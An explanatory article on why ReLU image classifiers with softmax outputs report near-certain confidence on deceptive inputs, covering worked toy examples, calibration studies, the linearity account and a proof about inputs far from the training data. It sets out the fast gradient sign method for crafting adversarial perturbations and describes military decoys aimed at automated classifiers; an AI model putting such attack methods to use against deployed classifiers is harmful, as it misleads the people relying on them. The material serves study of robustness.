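# Why ReLU networks and softmax outputs give high confidence on deceptive inputs

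## How a ReLU classifier turns an image into a confidence figure

An image classifier assigns an image to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" and "truck". Since the early 2010s most image classifiers have been neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants come from training on labelled examples. Many of these networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers inside the network with zero. They also end with the softmax, a formula that turns the network's raw scores for the classes into positive numbers that sum to one. The largest of these numbers is the network's confidence, and users commonly read it as the probability that the answer is right.

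A ReLU classifier can give a wrong class with nearly 100% confidence when the input is a mock-up of a real object, an object with a misleading pattern on it, a photograph with changes too small to notice, or plain noise. Some of the explanations researchers have offered are theorems about ReLU networks, and others rest on experiments with what networks learn from their data. All of them start from the same arithmetic, which can be shown with a network small enough to check by hand.

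### From pixels to logits

In this example, a network classifies a two-by-two-pixel greyscale image as a tank, truck or car. Its input is a vector, a list of brightness values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The upper pixels are 0.75 and 0.5, and the lower pixels are 0.25 and 0.

The first layer has three units. Each computes a weighted sum of the pixels and then applies the ReLU function, max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A "top" unit adds the upper pixels and subtracts the lower ones, which gives 1.25 − 0.25 = 1. A "left" unit adds the left-hand pixels and subtracts the right-hand ones, which gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A "bottom" unit adds the lower pixels and subtracts the upper ones, which gives −1, so its output is 0.

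The last layer takes weighted sums of these three outputs, one sum per class, with no ReLU afterwards:

- tank = top + 2 × left = 2
- truck = 2 × top − 2 × left = 1
- car = top − 2 × left + 3 × bottom = 0

These raw scores are the logits. A working network has many more layers and units, adds a constant to each sum, and gets its weights from training, but the operations are the same. Convolutional layers also compute weighted sums, applying one small set of weights at every position in the image.

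As long as the top and left units stay positive and the bottom unit stays at zero, one can multiply the two layers out. The truck logit, for instance, is four times the upper right pixel minus four times the lower left one. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives this multiplication for a network of any depth. All the images that switch on the same units form a linear region, a flat-sided block of the space of possible inputs, and within it the network is one linear function plus a constant. If the lower row of the toy image grows brighter than the upper row, the top unit falls to zero, the bottom unit becomes positive, and a different linear function applies. The two functions agree at the border, so the logits never jump. A network has a finite number of these regions, and the outermost ones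 extend to infinity.

### The softmax

The softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total. For K classes with logits z₁ to z_K, the output for class i is

exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)).

The table works this out for the toy network, and then for the same logits multiplied by five.

| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Output | Logit × 5 | exp(logit × 5) | Output |
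|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 2 | 7.39 | 67% | 10 | 22,026 | 99.3% |
| Truck | 1 | 2.72 | 24% | 5 | 148 | 0.7% |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 9% | 0 | 1 | 0.005% |

Multiplying the logits by five keeps the classes in the same order but turns a mild preference for "tank" into near-certainty. A change inside the network can easily scale the logits this way. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) rewrite each logit as the product of the length of the class's weight vector, the length of the last hidden layer's activation vector (the feature norm), and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If an input produces the same pattern of activations at five times the strength, its logits are therefore five times as large, ignoring constants.

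Softmax outputs depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 100 to all three logits in the table multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. The difference between two logits, called the log-odds, determines the ratio of their softmax outputs. With two classes, confidence reaches 99% when the larger logit exceeds the other by 4.6, and 99.9% when the difference is 6.9. With a thousand classes, if the other 999 logits are equal, the largest must exceed them by 11.5 for 99% confidence.

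### "Which of these?" and "is it any of these?"

The outputs also have to sum to one over the known classes, so the toy network must divide its 100% among tank, truck and car even if the picture shows a sheep. Logits of −98, −99 and −100 give "tank" the same 67% as before, even though all three are very low. The confidence figure therefore measures how strongly the network favours one known class over the others, but people who use it as a warning want to know whether the image belongs to any known class at all.

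In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) base a general critique on this gap ("out-of-distribution" is the literature's term for inputs unlike the training data). In one example, a classifier for cats and dogs receives a picture of an airplane. If the airplane happens to have a feature that separates cats from dogs, the confidence may be high, although an airplane resembles neither animal. Training on cats and dogs alone does not push a network to learn the features that would set airplanes apart.

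A classifier can also give low confidence to familiar images. Pearce and colleagues contrast a familiar but ambiguous input, a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, with an unfamiliar one, a picture of clothing given to a digit classifier. Low confidence would be reasonable for both. Li and colleagues found that these two kinds of input are hard to tell apart in ImageNet, the standard benchmark of labelled photographs in a thousand classes. Classifiers were markedly less confident on photographs that contain objects from several classes than on other familiar images, and confidence-type scores could barely separate them from photographs of classes outside the list.

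Adding a class for "anything else" may only partly fix the problem. Li and colleagues tried this with a network that classifies keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the examples of everything else. The extra class worked for bottles and cans but not for hamsters and mice, which have more in common with the known classes than with cups or skyscrapers.

The confidence figure still gives some indication of whether an image is unfamiliar. Pearce and colleagues trained networks on five collections of small images and compared their confidence on familiar images with their confidence on images from the other four collections. In random pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image, the familiar one had the higher confidence about 88% of the time, averaged over the five collections, where guessing would give 50%. Li and colleagues report much worse results for 14 networks trained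 on ImageNet. When they applied a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images to scores computed from the logits, it also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. The results differ partly because the studies used different measures. A score can rank most pairs correctly and still accept many unfamiliar images at a threshold that has to accept 95% of familiar ones. Hein and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) against photographs of house numbers. Its confidence ranked 85% of pairs correctly, but the 95% threshold accepted 78% of the house numbers.

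### Training and calibration

Training sets the weights by lowering the cross-entropy loss, which for each training image is minus the logarithm of the softmax output for the correct class. If the toy image really shows a tank, the loss is 0.41 at 67% confidence and 0.007 at 99.3%. The loss keeps falling as logits grow, even after the network classifies every training image correctly, so training tends to inflate the logits.

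The outputs can still reasonably be read as probabilities, because the loss, averaged over the data, is lowest when they equal the true probabilities of the classes. How close a given network comes is a matter of calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. A common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Penso (2025) points out in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* that in medical imaging, low-confidence images go to a physician for review, so a confident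 error may escape review.

Guo and colleagues found that an older five-layer network was well calibrated, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but its confidence exceeded its accuracy. Their preferred remedy, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one constant, which they fit on held-out images. Dividing the right-hand logits in the table by five gives the left-hand ones, which lowers the confidence without changing the answer. Guo and colleagues state that the method assumes the held-out and test images come from the same source as the training images.

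Image classifiers are no longer always overconfident on familiar images. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three older network designs with three newer ones and found the newer ones underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Of the six designs, only ResNet, one of the older three, uses ReLU; the others use smooth variants of it. Temperature scaling cut the calibration error of ConvNeXt, a newer design, from 0.094 to 0.016. But on heavily corrupted images, EVA, another newer design, was worse calibrated with temperature scaling than without it. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, found a similar trade-off across 420 networks and eight tasks, from satellite images to mammograms. Improving calibration on images from a new scanner or region often worsened it on familiar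 ones.

Calibration depends on both the network and the kind of images it is given. A network that is well calibrated on photographs of cats and trucks may not be on other kinds of input, and when an input belongs to none of the classes, every answer is wrong. The plain CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues was slightly overconfident on its test images, with 91% accuracy and an average confidence of 95%. On blurred random noise, its average confidence was still 82.5%. This figure varies a good deal with the training data, and a network for handwritten digits averaged only 46% on similar noise.

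### Four kinds of deceptive input

A small perturbation is a change to an image, bounded in size and often invisible, chosen to change the network's answer. For example, an attacker might use the network's weights to compute how to make each pixel in a photograph of a cat very slightly lighter or darker so that the network answers "truck" with high confidence. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. When Hein and colleagues perturbed the CIFAR-10 test images in this way, average confidence rounded to 100%, but they allowed each pixel value to move by up to a tenth of its full range, which is enough to be visible.

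A patch is a visible, local pattern on or near an object, such as a printed panel on a truck's roof that makes a classifier label the truck a car. Adversarial camouflage works the same way but covers most or all of the object's surface. Neither has to hide the object from people.

A decoy is a physical object built to be mistaken for another kind of object. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026) describes cheap inflatable tanks, aircraft and air defence systems, some from Chinese suppliers. Decoys can also target sensors other than cameras. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) describes unarmed Russian drones made of foam or wood, with a lens that gives them a radar signature close to that of an armed Shahed drone. Maurin, who founded a company that develops decoys, presents his account of how deception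 affects automated classifiers as a proposal rather than an observation.

Hein and colleagues made noise images, which show no object, by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixel values at random. They then blurred the images and stretched their contrast.

Any explanation must account for very different kinds of deceptive input. A perturbed photograph is very close to a real one, while noise is far from all real photographs. A good decoy is designed to look like the real object, so a person shown the same photograph might make the same mistake as the classifier, but they would be unlikely to do so with noise.

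### The competing explanations

The explanations are not mutually exclusive, and most address only some of these inputs. According to the linearity account, many tiny pixel changes, each in a well-chosen direction, add up to a large change in the logits, which the softmax then magnifies. Hein and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition, scaling up almost any input far enough drives a ReLU network's confidence towards 100%, though real images have a maximum brightness and cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Other proofs show that, for certain networks or kinds of data, most inputs can be changed slightly in a way that alters the classifier's answer.

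The remaining accounts concern features, the patterns in an image to which a network responds. According to one, networks rely on non-robust features, which predict the class in real data but which a small perturbation can reverse. In the superposition account, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and an input can activate one through its overlap with another. Pearce and colleagues describe a different kind of overlap, in which an unfamiliar input and a familiar one produce the same activations in the last hidden layer. No score computed from those activations can then distinguish the two inputs.

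## The linearity derivation: small changes add up and the softmax magnifies the sum

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used optimisation to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a wrong class of their choosing. For every image and every network they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. They tentatively attributed this to non-linearity. A deep network's output is a highly non-linear function of the pixels, so the wrong answers might lie in tiny "pockets" of the input space. A randomly chosen image would almost never land in a pocket, yet every real image would have one close to it, much as every real number has a rational number close to it.

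Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are easy to fool because they are too linear, rather than too non-linear. The 2013 results already contained some evidence for this. Szegedy and colleagues had tested softmax classifiers with no hidden layer, whose logits are linear in the pixels, on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits. The most accurate of these classifiers got every training image wrong after an average change of 0.062 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a network with two hidden layers, the figure was 0.058. If extreme non-linearity were the cause, the linear classifier should have been much harder to fool.

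### Many small changes in one direction

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that an attacker may change each of n inputs by at most e. Changing input i by ηᵢ moves the score by wᵢηᵢ, so the attacker does best to change every input by the full e, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The changes then all push the score the same way, and it moves by

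e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = e·m·n,

where m is the average size of a weight. No single input has moved by more than e, but the score has moved by an amount that grows with the number of inputs.

For images, a natural choice of e is 1/255, because an ordinary 8-bit image stores brightness in steps of that size. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should not respond to differences too small for the sensor or the file to record.

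Suppose a two-class classifier takes images of 100 by 100 pixels. Each of the 10,000 pixels has a weight of +0.2 or −0.2 in the log-odds of the right class. The classifier gives the right class a probability of 95%, which corresponds to log-odds of 2.94. Changing every pixel by one brightness step (1/255) in the direction that favors the wrong class lowers the log-odds by 10,000 × 0.2 / 255 = 7.84. The log-odds are then −4.90, which the softmax converts to a probability of 99.3% for the wrong class.

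Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down, about half the changes help the right class and half hurt it, so they nearly cancel. The typical shift is e·m·√n, or 0.08, so the confidence typically stays between 94.6% and 95.4%. The attacker's choice of signs makes changes of the same size a hundred times as effective, and would make them a thousand times as effective with a million pixels. This is why a classifier can tolerate camera noise and still fail on a perturbation that looks no worse.

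### The fast gradient sign method

A ReLU network is linear only within each linear region, but an attacker can use the same recipe with the network's local slopes in place of the weights. Let J be the loss for the correct class. Its gradient is the list of slopes g₁ to gₙ, which give the rate at which J rises as each pixel grows brighter. For a small change η,

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ.

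This is a linear score again, with the slopes as weights. If no pixel may change by more than e, the largest increase comes from

η = e × sign(gradient of J),

and it raises the loss by about e times the sum of the slopes' sizes. Goodfellow and colleagues named this step the fast gradient sign method. It is fast because backpropagation, the routine that computes slopes during training, delivers the whole gradient in one pass, whereas the 2013 search had to solve an optimisation problem for each image. On GoogLeNet, a large network for ImageNet photographs, they show a photograph whose class changes at e = 0.007, roughly the smallest step in an 8-bit image as that network represents it.

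In the three-class toy network from the previous section, the tank logit minus the truck logit is 3 × upper left − 5 × upper right + 5 × lower left − 3 × lower right throughout the linear region that contains the example image. For that image, the difference is 1. The absolute values of the weights sum to 16, so a sign step of size e lowers the difference by 16e. With e = 0.1, the pixels go from 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 to 0.65, 0.6, 0.15 and 0.1. The same units stay active, the difference falls to −0.6, and the network classifies the image as a truck with 52% confidence. With only four pixels, the attacker must change each one by more than 1/16 of the brightness range, or about 16 brightness steps, to change the classification.

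In a real network the step may cross into other linear regions, where the slopes differ. Goodfellow and colleagues expected the method to work anyway, because designers choose ReLU and similar units to make networks nearly linear and so easier to train, and tune networks with smoother units to stay mostly in their nearly linear range. Their paper includes a plot of a network's ten logits for one MNIST digit as e varies along the sign direction. The curves consist of long, nearly straight pieces, and the wrong answers persist over a wide range of e. If the wrong answers occurred only in tiny pockets, they would come and go as e changed. A plot for one digit is weak evidence about networks in general, and later experiments have tested more directly how linear trained networks are.

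Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues checked the linear approximation more broadly in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018). Across the networks they trained, the average gradient size correlated closely with how easily small perturbations changed the answer. They concluded that the linear term accounts for an essential part of the vulnerability, although higher-order terms could in principle dominate for changes of finite size.

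### When the shift is large enough

The shift e·m·n, and with it the vulnerability of an image, grows in proportion to the number of pixels only if the weights stay the same size as the image grows. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that they normally do not. Before training, the standard recipe draws each unit's weights at random with a variance of 1/n, which keeps the unit's output at about the same size however many inputs it has. A typical weight is then 1/√n, and the shift grows as e·√n. For 10,000 pixels, a typical starting weight would be 0.01, one twentieth of the 0.2 used in the worked example. The sign step would then lower the log-odds by only 0.39, and the probability would fall from 95% to 93%.

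Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, for a wide class of ReLU networks, the vulnerability before training grows with the square root of the number of inputs, almost regardless of architecture. In their experiments this growth persisted after training, but it weakened and finally disappeared as they increased a regularisation penalty on the network's sensitivity to its inputs.

The answer changes only if the shift, e times the sum of the weights' sizes, exceeds the unaltered image's log-odds in favour of the right class, and those log-odds may also grow with the size of the image. Tanay and Griffin (2016) made this objection in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They tested it by training two linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s, one on the original MNIST images and one on versions enlarged to 200 by 200 pixels, which have about fifty times as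 many inputs. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making either one fail on 99% of the test digits required changing the pixels by about 0.16 on average, so enlarging the images had not made the classifier easier to fool.

They also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The images measure 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. Its answer changes only when the right half is shifted past mid-grey, about 128 brightness steps per pixel, and by then a person would hesitate too. This classifier is as linear as the one in the worked example and has the same number of inputs, 10,000.

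The difference comes from how the evidence in the image is arranged. In the black-and-white problem, all 5,000 pixels are strong evidence for the same class, so changing each pixel by one brightness step removes less than 1% of the score. In the worked example, the absolute values of the weights add up to 2,000, yet the image's log-odds are only 2.94, so nearly all the evidence cancels out. Linearity makes a classifier vulnerable to small perturbations when its decisions depend on a small surplus of evidence spread over many inputs. The derivation does not show that trained networks decide this way, which depends on the data and on what the networks learn from it.

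### Why far-away inputs get extreme probabilities

Shrinking a classifier's weights can make its wrong answers less confident without making them any harder to cause. If all the weights in the worked example are divided by five, along with any constant, the log-odds before and after the attack shrink by the same factor. The classifier then gives the right class 64% before the attack and the wrong class 73% after it. The answer still changes at the same e, because that depends on the size of the shift relative to the original score. The error is less confident because confidence depends on the overall scale of the logits.

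Logits that are linear in the input grow without limit as the input moves away from the boundary between two classes, and the softmax turns a large difference into near-certainty. This may look like a defect of the formula, but there is a standard case in which it is exactly right. Suppose that the inputs of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The means are μ₁ and μ₀, both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the inputs vary and co-vary, and the classes make up fractions π₁ and π₀ of the data. The density of class k at an input x is proportional to

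exp(−½ (x − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μₖ)).

By Bayes' rule, the true log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities plus the logarithm of π₁/π₀. When one expands the two squares, each contains the same term xᵀΣ⁻¹x, and the subtraction removes it. What remains is

log-odds = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ x − ½ (μ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₁ − μ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₀) + ln(π₁/π₀).

This is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A linear classifier with a softmax output can represent the true probabilities exactly here, and those probabilities approach one far from the boundary.

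For a single input x and two equally common classes with means of −1 and +1 and a variance of 1, the log-odds are 2x. At x = 1, the centre of the upper class, the true probability of that class is 88%. At x = 10 it is above 99.9999%, even though such an input is practically impossible under either class; the density of the upper class there is less than three billionths of a billionth of its peak. The probability is still correct, because it measures only how likely one known class is relative to the other.

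The exact linear form depends on the equal covariances. If one class varies more than the other, the squared terms do not cancel, and the wider class becomes more probable far away on both sides. In one dimension, the output then approaches certainty even sooner. An input can also move any distance without changing the log-odds if it moves in a direction that keeps the weighted sum constant. For ReLU networks, Hein and colleagues' theorem on scaled-up inputs gives a related result without assumptions about the data distribution.

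The Gaussian case also helps explain the small perturbation in the worked example. Suppose the 10,000 pixels vary independently with equal variance, and the 95% image is typical of its class. The formula implies that the two classes differ in average pixel brightness by only 0.0029, or three quarters of a brightness step. Moving every pixel by a full step takes the image past the average of the other class. Under these assumptions the change to 99.3% is correct, because the altered image is more likely to come from the other class. People consider it an error only because they do not classify images by differences they cannot see.

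### Why training enlarges the logits

Cross-entropy training favours larger weights, and so higher confidence, whenever the network can classify all its training images correctly. Scaling the weights down would make the classifier more cautious without changing its predicted classes, but it would raise the loss. With two classes, the loss for one image is ln(1 + exp(−s)), where s is the log-odds in favour of the correct class. If some set of weights makes s positive for every training image, doubling those weights doubles every s and lowers every loss. Doubling them again lowers the losses further, so the loss approaches zero as the weights grow, but no finite weights reach it.

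In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) worked out how fast a linear classifier's weights grow under gradient descent, the basic training procedure that repeatedly moves the weights a small step against the slope of the loss. When s is large, the loss and the size of its slope are both close to exp(−s). The growth rate of s is therefore proportional to exp(−s), which gives s = ln t after t steps. Soudry and colleagues proved that the weight vector grows as ln t in a fixed direction, apart from a remainder that becomes negligible by comparison. This direction puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Ignoring the remainder, the log-odds of those examples reach 6.9 after a thousand steps and 13.8 after a million, so their confidence rises from 99.9% to 99.9999%.

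The growth is slow but has no limit. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly lengthening the weight vector while slowly turning it towards its final direction. According to *Position* (2026), Lyu and Li extended the result in 2020 to deep networks in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a power of that factor, as in ReLU networks without added constants. They also saw the separation between classes, adjusted for the size of the weights, keep rising after the networks had fitted all their training images from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

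Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, examined the updates in small ReLU networks. Once a network classified all its training examples correctly, the updates pointed largely in the direction that multiplies all logits by a common factor, which lowers the loss without changing any answer. Rounding stops this process in practice. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding less than about one eight-millionth to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. With two classes, the computed confidence is therefore exactly 100% and the computed loss exactly zero once the logits differ by about 16. Their main task was arithmetic with remainders, and they trained without weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, so the effect is probably weaker in a typical image classifier.

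Their remedy was to remove from each update the part that only rescales the logits. Hedges (2025) tested this on CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the labels in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration*. The networks were as accurate as those trained the ordinary way but less overconfident, including on corrupted images. This is better evidence than a correlation because Hedges changed the rescaling and then observed the confidence.

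When the network misclassifies an image, larger logits make it more confident in the wrong answer. Guo and colleagues used this in 2017 to explain why the networks of the time were overconfident. In their 110-layer network, continued training lowered the test error from 29% to 27% but increased the test loss, so the network classified more images correctly while its probabilities got worse. Stronger weight decay, which gives the training objective a finite minimum, improved calibration well beyond the point where it stopped improving accuracy.

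Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) later made the link between long training and poor calibration more exact in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. They studied linear classifiers trained on data whose labels are partly random. These classifiers have more weights than training examples, so they can fit every label, including the random ones. They proved that if training runs to its limit, the calibration error stays above a fixed positive value, but with a well-chosen stopping time, it approaches zero as the amount of data grows. That stopping time depends on the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice.

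*Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split in small networks on CIFAR-10. Muon, a recent training method, produced unusually large logit differences on the training images. Calibration error on those images fell almost to zero because the network was certain and right, but the same network was severely overconfident on test images. Training had raised the logit of the correct class only for the training images.

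The training objective tends to make logits grow, but other choices can outweigh this tendency. The newer designs that Hekler and colleagues tested, which had extensive pre-training and stronger regularisation than older networks, are underconfident on familiar photographs. But when the photographs were corrupted or came from a harder collection, confidence generally rose relative to accuracy across the six designs, though much less in the newer ones. Logit growth alone therefore cannot explain high confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

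### The measurements of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues compared three types of classifier. Softmax regression is the purely linear one. A maxout network is piecewise linear, like a ReLU network, because each of its units outputs the largest of several linear functions. In an RBF (radial basis function) network, each class has a centre, and the output for that class falls towards zero as the input moves away from the centre.

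| Classifier | Data | Input | Error | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | Sign step, e = 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout | MNIST | Sign step, e = 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF | MNIST | Sign step, e = 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10 | Sign step, e = 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Softmax regression | MNIST | Gaussian noise | 59.8% | 70.8% |
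| Maxout | MNIST | Gaussian noise | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| RBF | MNIST | Gaussian noise | 0% | none wrong |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 93.4% | 84.4% |

The MNIST perturbations were clearly visible, since a change of 0.25 is a quarter of the brightness range. The paper's justification is that the digits are essentially black and white and remain easy to read. For CIFAR-10, e is measured on rescaled pixel values with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5.

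Softmax regression was wrong more often than the maxout network on perturbed digits, but less confident. Linearity therefore seems to be enough to cause the errors, while the very high confidence came from the deeper networks. Larger logits could explain that confidence, but the paper does not report logit sizes.

For the noise test, the researchers drew each pixel from a Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They counted any class probability above 50% as an error, since noise shows no digit. The maxout network was confident on almost all of the noise, as one would expect if logits grow with distance from the data. But only about a third of the pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and half are negative, so no camera could record these inputs. The network's errors were also spread very unevenly across the classes, with 45.3% labelled as 5s and none as 8s.

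The RBF results are the paper's main evidence that a less linear classifier would have low confidence when it is wrong. The RBF network's average confidence was 60.6% on ordinary test digits and 1.2% on the perturbed digits it got wrong. The largest of ten softmax outputs can never be below 10%, so the RBF network cannot have used a softmax, and the comparison changed the output layer as well as the linearity. The RBF network's outputs can all be low together, in effect answering "none of these". The output layer clearly matters by itself. When the researchers replaced the maxout network's softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit, its error on noise fell from 98.35% to 68%, with an average confidence of 87.9% on the remaining mistakes. The linearity of the hidden units and the forced choice of the softmax each seem to contribute, but the RBF comparison doesn't show how much.

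The RBF network still misclassified more than half of the perturbed digits. The researchers also tried deeper RBF networks and other strongly non-linear designs, but every one that resisted perturbations did badly on its training data.

Other remedies failed in ways that fit the linear account. Averaging twelve maxout networks left the error at 91.1% when the perturbation targeted all twelve. A classifier that also modelled the digits themselves might have been expected to recognise fakes, but it misclassified 97.5% of the perturbed digits. Training on digits whose pixels were each randomly raised or lowered by e reduced the error only to 86.2%, as expected if random changes cancel.

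Adversarial training, in which the network trains on sign-step images recomputed as its weights change, worked much better. It reduced a maxout network's error on such images from 89.4% to 17.9% and slightly improved its accuracy on ordinary digits. The network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%, so the training made errors rarer but did not make the network much less confident when it was wrong.

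Goodfellow and colleagues also wanted to explain why a perturbed image made for one network often fools another. They hypothesized that networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, so a perturbation that opposes one network's weights also opposes the others'. To test this, they made adversarial examples with a maxout network and gave the ones it misclassified to a softmax regression classifier and an RBF network. Softmax regression chose the same wrong class as the maxout network in 54.6% of cases, and the RBF network did so in 16.0%. Among only the images that each classifier also misclassified, agreement with the maxout network was 84.6% for softmax regression and 54.3% for the RBF network.

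If the nine wrong digits were equally likely, two unrelated classifiers would agree about 11% of the time, so the 84.6% is good evidence that the maxout network's errors have a large linear component. The RBF figure is harder to interpret. The paper attributes it to the RBF network behaving partly like a linear classifier, but the perturbed digits might also contain features that very different classifiers associate with the wrong class. The 2013 measurements are also mixed. Perturbations made for a heavily regularised linear classifier fooled two-hidden-layer networks on nearly half the images, while smaller ones made for a lightly regularised linear classifier fooled them on only 2% to 4%.

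### What the linear account leaves open

The success of adversarial training shows that piecewise linear units do not make failure inevitable. The maxout networks with 17.9% and 89.4% error used the same kind of unit and differed only in their training. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a network with a hidden layer, unlike a purely linear classifier, can in principle be nearly flat around each training image and still separate the classes, but ordinary training never requires this. The account therefore explains how a network with unsuitable weights fails, but explains much less about why ordinary training produces such weights.

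Tanay and Griffin point out that the formula e·m·n also does not predict what kind of perturbation a given problem will produce. The perturbations that fool a linear classifier on MNIST are visible and look roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, whereas those that fool GoogLeNet are invisible and look like noise. Tanay and Griffin propose instead that the boundary between classes can tilt until it lies very close to the data, along directions in which real images hardly vary. Such a tilt barely lowers accuracy, and stronger regularisation reduces the tilt. This can happen in a linear classifier, so their proposal adds a condition to the linear account more than it replaces it.

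The tilting idea also has problems. In *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, a survey of the competing hypotheses, Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) cite an experiment by Izmailov and colleagues. Removing the low-variation features barely made classifiers more robust, while removing features that carried little information about the class helped much more. Serban and colleagues concluded that the evidence was not enough to reject the linearity hypothesis, but that linear behaviour could not be the only cause.

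The derivation predicts very little about decoys. An inflatable tank does not differ from another object by one brightness step per pixel, and nobody chose its pixels to match the signs of a network's weights. If it reproduces the patterns that raise the tank logit, a linear score will be high for the same reason as with a real tank, and large logits will make the answer confident. Which patterns those are depends on what the network has learned.

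## Proofs about inputs far from the training data

The slopes of a deep network's logits change each time the input crosses into a new linear region, so the linearity account does not establish what happens to the logits far from the training data. Hein and colleagues proved that when almost any input to a ReLU network is multiplied by a larger and larger factor, one class's logit pulls ahead of all the others and its softmax output approaches 1. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, max and average pooling, and leaky ReLU, a variant that shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero. It holds for any weights that meet one mild condition, regardless of how they were obtained.

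### The proof

Let x be an image, written as a vector, and let a be a positive factor. As a grows, the scaled image ax moves along the ray that starts at the all-zero image and passes through x.

1. Every linear region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Within a region, the input to each hidden unit is a linear function plus a constant, so requiring that unit to be on (or off) keeps only the points on one side of a flat boundary. The region is what remains after one such cut per hidden unit, and cuts of this kind always leave a convex shape.
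2. The ray eventually enters one region and never leaves it. There are finitely many regions, so a ray that changed region infinitely often would have to come back to one it had left. But the stretch between the two visits would lie inside that region, by convexity, so the ray could not have left it.
3. In this final region, the logit of class k is a × sₖ + cₖ. The slope sₖ is the sum of the pixels of x weighted by the region's weights for class k, and cₖ is a constant.
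4. Let m be the class with the largest slope. Its log-odds against any other class j are a(sₘ − sⱼ) + (cₘ − cⱼ), which grow without limit whatever the constants are. The softmax output for m is

1 / (1 + the sum over all other classes j of exp(−a(sₘ − sⱼ) − (cₘ − cⱼ))),

and every term in the sum shrinks to zero, so the output tends to 1.

Step 4 fails if two classes tie for the largest slope. If their weights differ, they tie only for images on a flat slice of the input space with no volume, so the theorem holds for "almost any" input. If two classes have identical weights in a region, they tie for every image there. Hein and colleagues therefore assume that no region's weight matrix, which has one row per class, contains two identical rows. They find it hardly imaginable that normal training would produce identical rows, unless the network's output is constant anyway.

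The condition is stricter than necessary, because the proof only has to rule out a tie for the steepest slope. The toy network from the first section violates the condition. Wherever only the bottom unit is active, the tank and truck logits are both zero, so their rows are identical. The car logit is three times the bottom unit's output, so it still grows while the other two stay at zero.

### What happens along one ray

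Suppose a ray is already in its final region at a = 1, and the logits there are 0.6a for tank, 0.5a + 1 for truck and −1.1a for car.

| a | Tank | Truck | Car | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.5 | −1.1 | Truck | 68% |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | −11 | Tie | 50% |
| 100 | 60 | 51 | −110 | Tank | 99.99% |

The confidence does not rise steadily. The truck logit starts 1 higher, so the network picks truck near the origin, but the tank logit has the larger slope and eventually overtakes it. The class that a network picks far out on a ray can therefore differ from the one it picks for the original image.

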